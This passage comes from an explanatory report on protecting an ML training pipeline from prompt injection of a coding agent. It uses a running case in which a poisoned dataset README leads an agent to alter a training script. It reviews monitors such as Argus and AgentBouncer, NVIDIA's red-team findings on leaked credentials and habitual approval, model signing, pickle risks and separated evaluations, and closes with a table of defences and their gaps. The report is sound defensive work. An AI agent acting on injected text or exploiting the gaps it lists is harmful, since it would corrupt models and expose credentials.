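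Kashyap and colleagues measured only one overhead, the 21.2 milliseconds Argus takes to attach to an agent. They did not report how long actions waited for approval or how much overhead the second model added, so the figure can't be compared with AgentBouncer's 47 seconds.

Argus doesn't protect against attacks that use only permitted actions. The researchers' example is writing wrong content to a file the user asked the agent to edit. In the failing training job, that file is the training script. Argus also monitors only the agent and the processes it starts, so it would not monitor the nightly job that runs the altered script.

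### Credentials, networks and approval

NVIDIA's red team spent six months assessing AI agents and kept finding the same weaknesses. Too many people could use the agents, which could run any code, access the network without restriction, and read secrets. Limiting network access made attacks slower and less reliable, because the testers then had to work through the agent itself. But some agents still revealed credentials in the chat window.

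Developers commonly put secrets in environment variables to avoid saving them to disk. This is reasonable when only their own code runs on the machine, but an agent with a shell can read the variables. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends starting a sandbox with few or no credentials and using a *credential broker*, a separate service that issues short-lived tokens when a task needs them.

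An injected command can use a token immediately, so the token's permissions matter more than its lifetime. A 15-minute expiry mostly protects against a thief who finds the token later, such as the next day.

In the case of the failing training job, the company should remove the registry credential from the agent's environment. It should also remove the credential from the training job, because the agent can edit that job's script. The training job could save each new model to a holding area, and a separate upload job, with code the agent can't change, would hold the only credential that can write to the registry.

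This works only if the registry offers narrow enough permissions. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that on Hugging Face at the time, any organisation member with write access could change all of the organisation's models. An attacker who stole a token from one project could therefore have damaged the others.

NVIDIA recommends blocking every outside network connection except those the task needs, using controls that the agent can't change. In the failing training job, this would stop the injected command from contacting the attacker's server, but not from editing local files. The attacker might also be able to use a permitted site, for example by publishing a malicious package in a public repository.

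NVIDIA also recommends that the operating system block changes to any files outside the agent's working folder, and to the agent's own configuration files even inside it. Otherwise, an injected command could leave instructions or code that run later, outside the sandbox.

Human approval has failed in practice because people approve requests out of habit or rely on a misleading explanation from the agent. Lists of permitted commands have failed too, because a permitted command can often start a forbidden one. NVIDIA still recommends approval for unusual actions that would break the sandbox's rules, but says the software should ask every time instead of reusing an earlier answer. A user's approval of one legitimate change to a startup file doesn't cover later changes. Some actions should stay blocked even if the user approves them.

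The same guidance does not cover the risk that an agent produces manipulated output, which NVIDIA treats as the user's responsibility. Such output includes harmful edits to training scripts, so teams need other ways to catch them.

### Signed models and hashed datasets

A *hash* is a short string calculated from a file's contents, so changing the file changes the hash. To sign a model, software calculates a hash for each of the model's files, lists the hashes and signs the list with the publisher's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the publisher signed the list and that the files still match it. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The tool works with models of any size or format.

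NVIDIA now signs all the models it hosts in its public catalogue, and OpenSSF describes a successful signing trial with Kaggle, a site where people share datasets and models. Neither example shows how many users check the signatures. Older evidence suggests signing was rare. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that requiring signatures increased their number, that good tools improved their quality, and that most people who started signing kept doing it.

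A signature may also cover a different file from the one people use. Many users run a *quantised* model, a smaller version with less precise weights, often made by someone other than the original publisher. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such models. None contained enough information for an outsider to recreate the file exactly and confirm that it came from the signed original.

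For four repositories, the researchers supplied only two details that the documentation had left out, and could then reproduce seven of eight files exactly. The person who makes a quantised model can sign it, but the signature only proves who made it, so a dishonest maker could sign a model that contains a backdoor.

Datasets can have hashes too. If the company whose training job failed had approved one copy of the outside dataset and recorded its hash, the job would have kept using that copy. The format change would not have broken the job, and the agent would have had no reason to open the new README that night. The company would still have to review the dataset and its README before each update.

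*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a trial system that connects these checks. An engineer submits a dataset, a model and settings, and the system trains the model and produces a signed record of the inputs and outputs. The record would expose a swapped dataset, but not one that was already poisoned when the engineer submitted it. The trial version handles only fairly simple models for tables and images.

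Outsiders can rarely make such checks on public models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face named their training datasets in the field meant for this. For the rest, a user may not know which dataset to check.

### Safe file formats in practice

The safetensors format stops a model file from running code when a program loads it. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* calls it the default format on the company's site, but pickle files are still common there. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025, about 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle model, and 21% had models only in that format. Many repositories keep a pickle copy alongside the safer one for older software.

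PyTorch's restricted loader protects users who have to open pickle files, but it can't load every such file. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, and 15.4% had at least one model that needed a function the loader forbids. Some libraries turn the loader off so that their models will work, which removes the protection.

PickleBall analyzes a library's source code to determine which functions its models need, and permits only those. In its developers' test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones.

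People are still publishing pickle files. *DITTO* (2026) found 9,544 model files that used pickle in popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month. Hugging Face's scanner had results for 8,859 of the files. It rated 21 unsafe and advised caution for 2,998, about a third. Users are likely to ignore a warning that appears so often, especially since it can appear on harmless models.

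A company that trains its own models can avoid most of this by accepting only safetensors files in its model registry. This rule also protects the machines that later evaluate and serve the model.

### Reviewed code and separate evaluations

To catch a harmful edit to the training script, the company could require a second person to review every change and have the nightly job run only the approved version. Each time it runs, the job would need to check the hashes of the script, the job's settings and any other code it loads. If it checked only the script, the attacker could change the settings or the other code instead.

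Review is slower than letting the agent repair the job alone, and reviewers make mistakes, but it is one of the few checks that directly examine the contents of the edit. AgentBouncer and Argus mostly check whether the agent is allowed to change a file.

Researchers have also tried to check the training process. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that in *Proof-of-Learning*, the trainer saves copies of the model during training and records the data used between saves. A checker then repeats part of the training and compares the results. This can expose a model that didn't come from the recorded process. But if the checker reruns a script that contains the attacker's line, the results will match, so the checker needs to start from an approved script.

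Evaluations should run from a separate account, with test data and scoring code that the agent and the training job can't change. The evaluation account needs only read access to the new model, and the upload job should refuse any model without a passing result from that account. A test that nobody has tampered with can still miss a backdoor.

Outsiders can count pickle files on a public site, but they can't see whether a company reviews its training code or separates its evaluations. The available figures are therefore weak evidence of how well private pipelines are protected.

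### Defences in the failing training job

Some of these defences interrupt one of the four links from text to command. Others act after the command has run and are meant to keep the damage out of the deployed model. The table includes the main defences from earlier sections for comparison.

| Defence | What it interrupts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approved copy of the dataset and its README | The attacker's text reaching the model | Hostile text in the approved copy or in other sources |
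| Trained resistance and detectors | The model acting on the text | Adaptive attacks and repeated attempts |
| Labels on untrusted data | The text influencing a command | False facts that the policy lets through; strict rules also block the repair |
| Container or virtual machine | The command's access to the rest of the computer | The script, data and credentials inside the sandbox |
| AgentBouncer or Argus | Harmful system calls | A bad edit to a script that the agent is allowed to change |
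| Network limits | Downloads from the attacker and theft of data | Misuse of permitted sites; changes to local files |
| No registry write access for the agent or training job | Direct replacement of the company's model | A bad model that the normal pipeline trains and uploads |
| Reviewed training code, with its hash checked | The nightly job running an altered script | Mistakes by the reviewer; poisoned data |
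| Hashed dataset | Unnoticed changes to approved data | Data that was poisoned before approval |
| Signed model | Replacement of the model after signing | A bad model that the company signs itself |
| Safetensors files only | Code running when a program loads the model | Backdoors in the weights |
| Evaluation from a separate account | False scores; release of a model that fails the tests | Backdoors with an unknown trigger |
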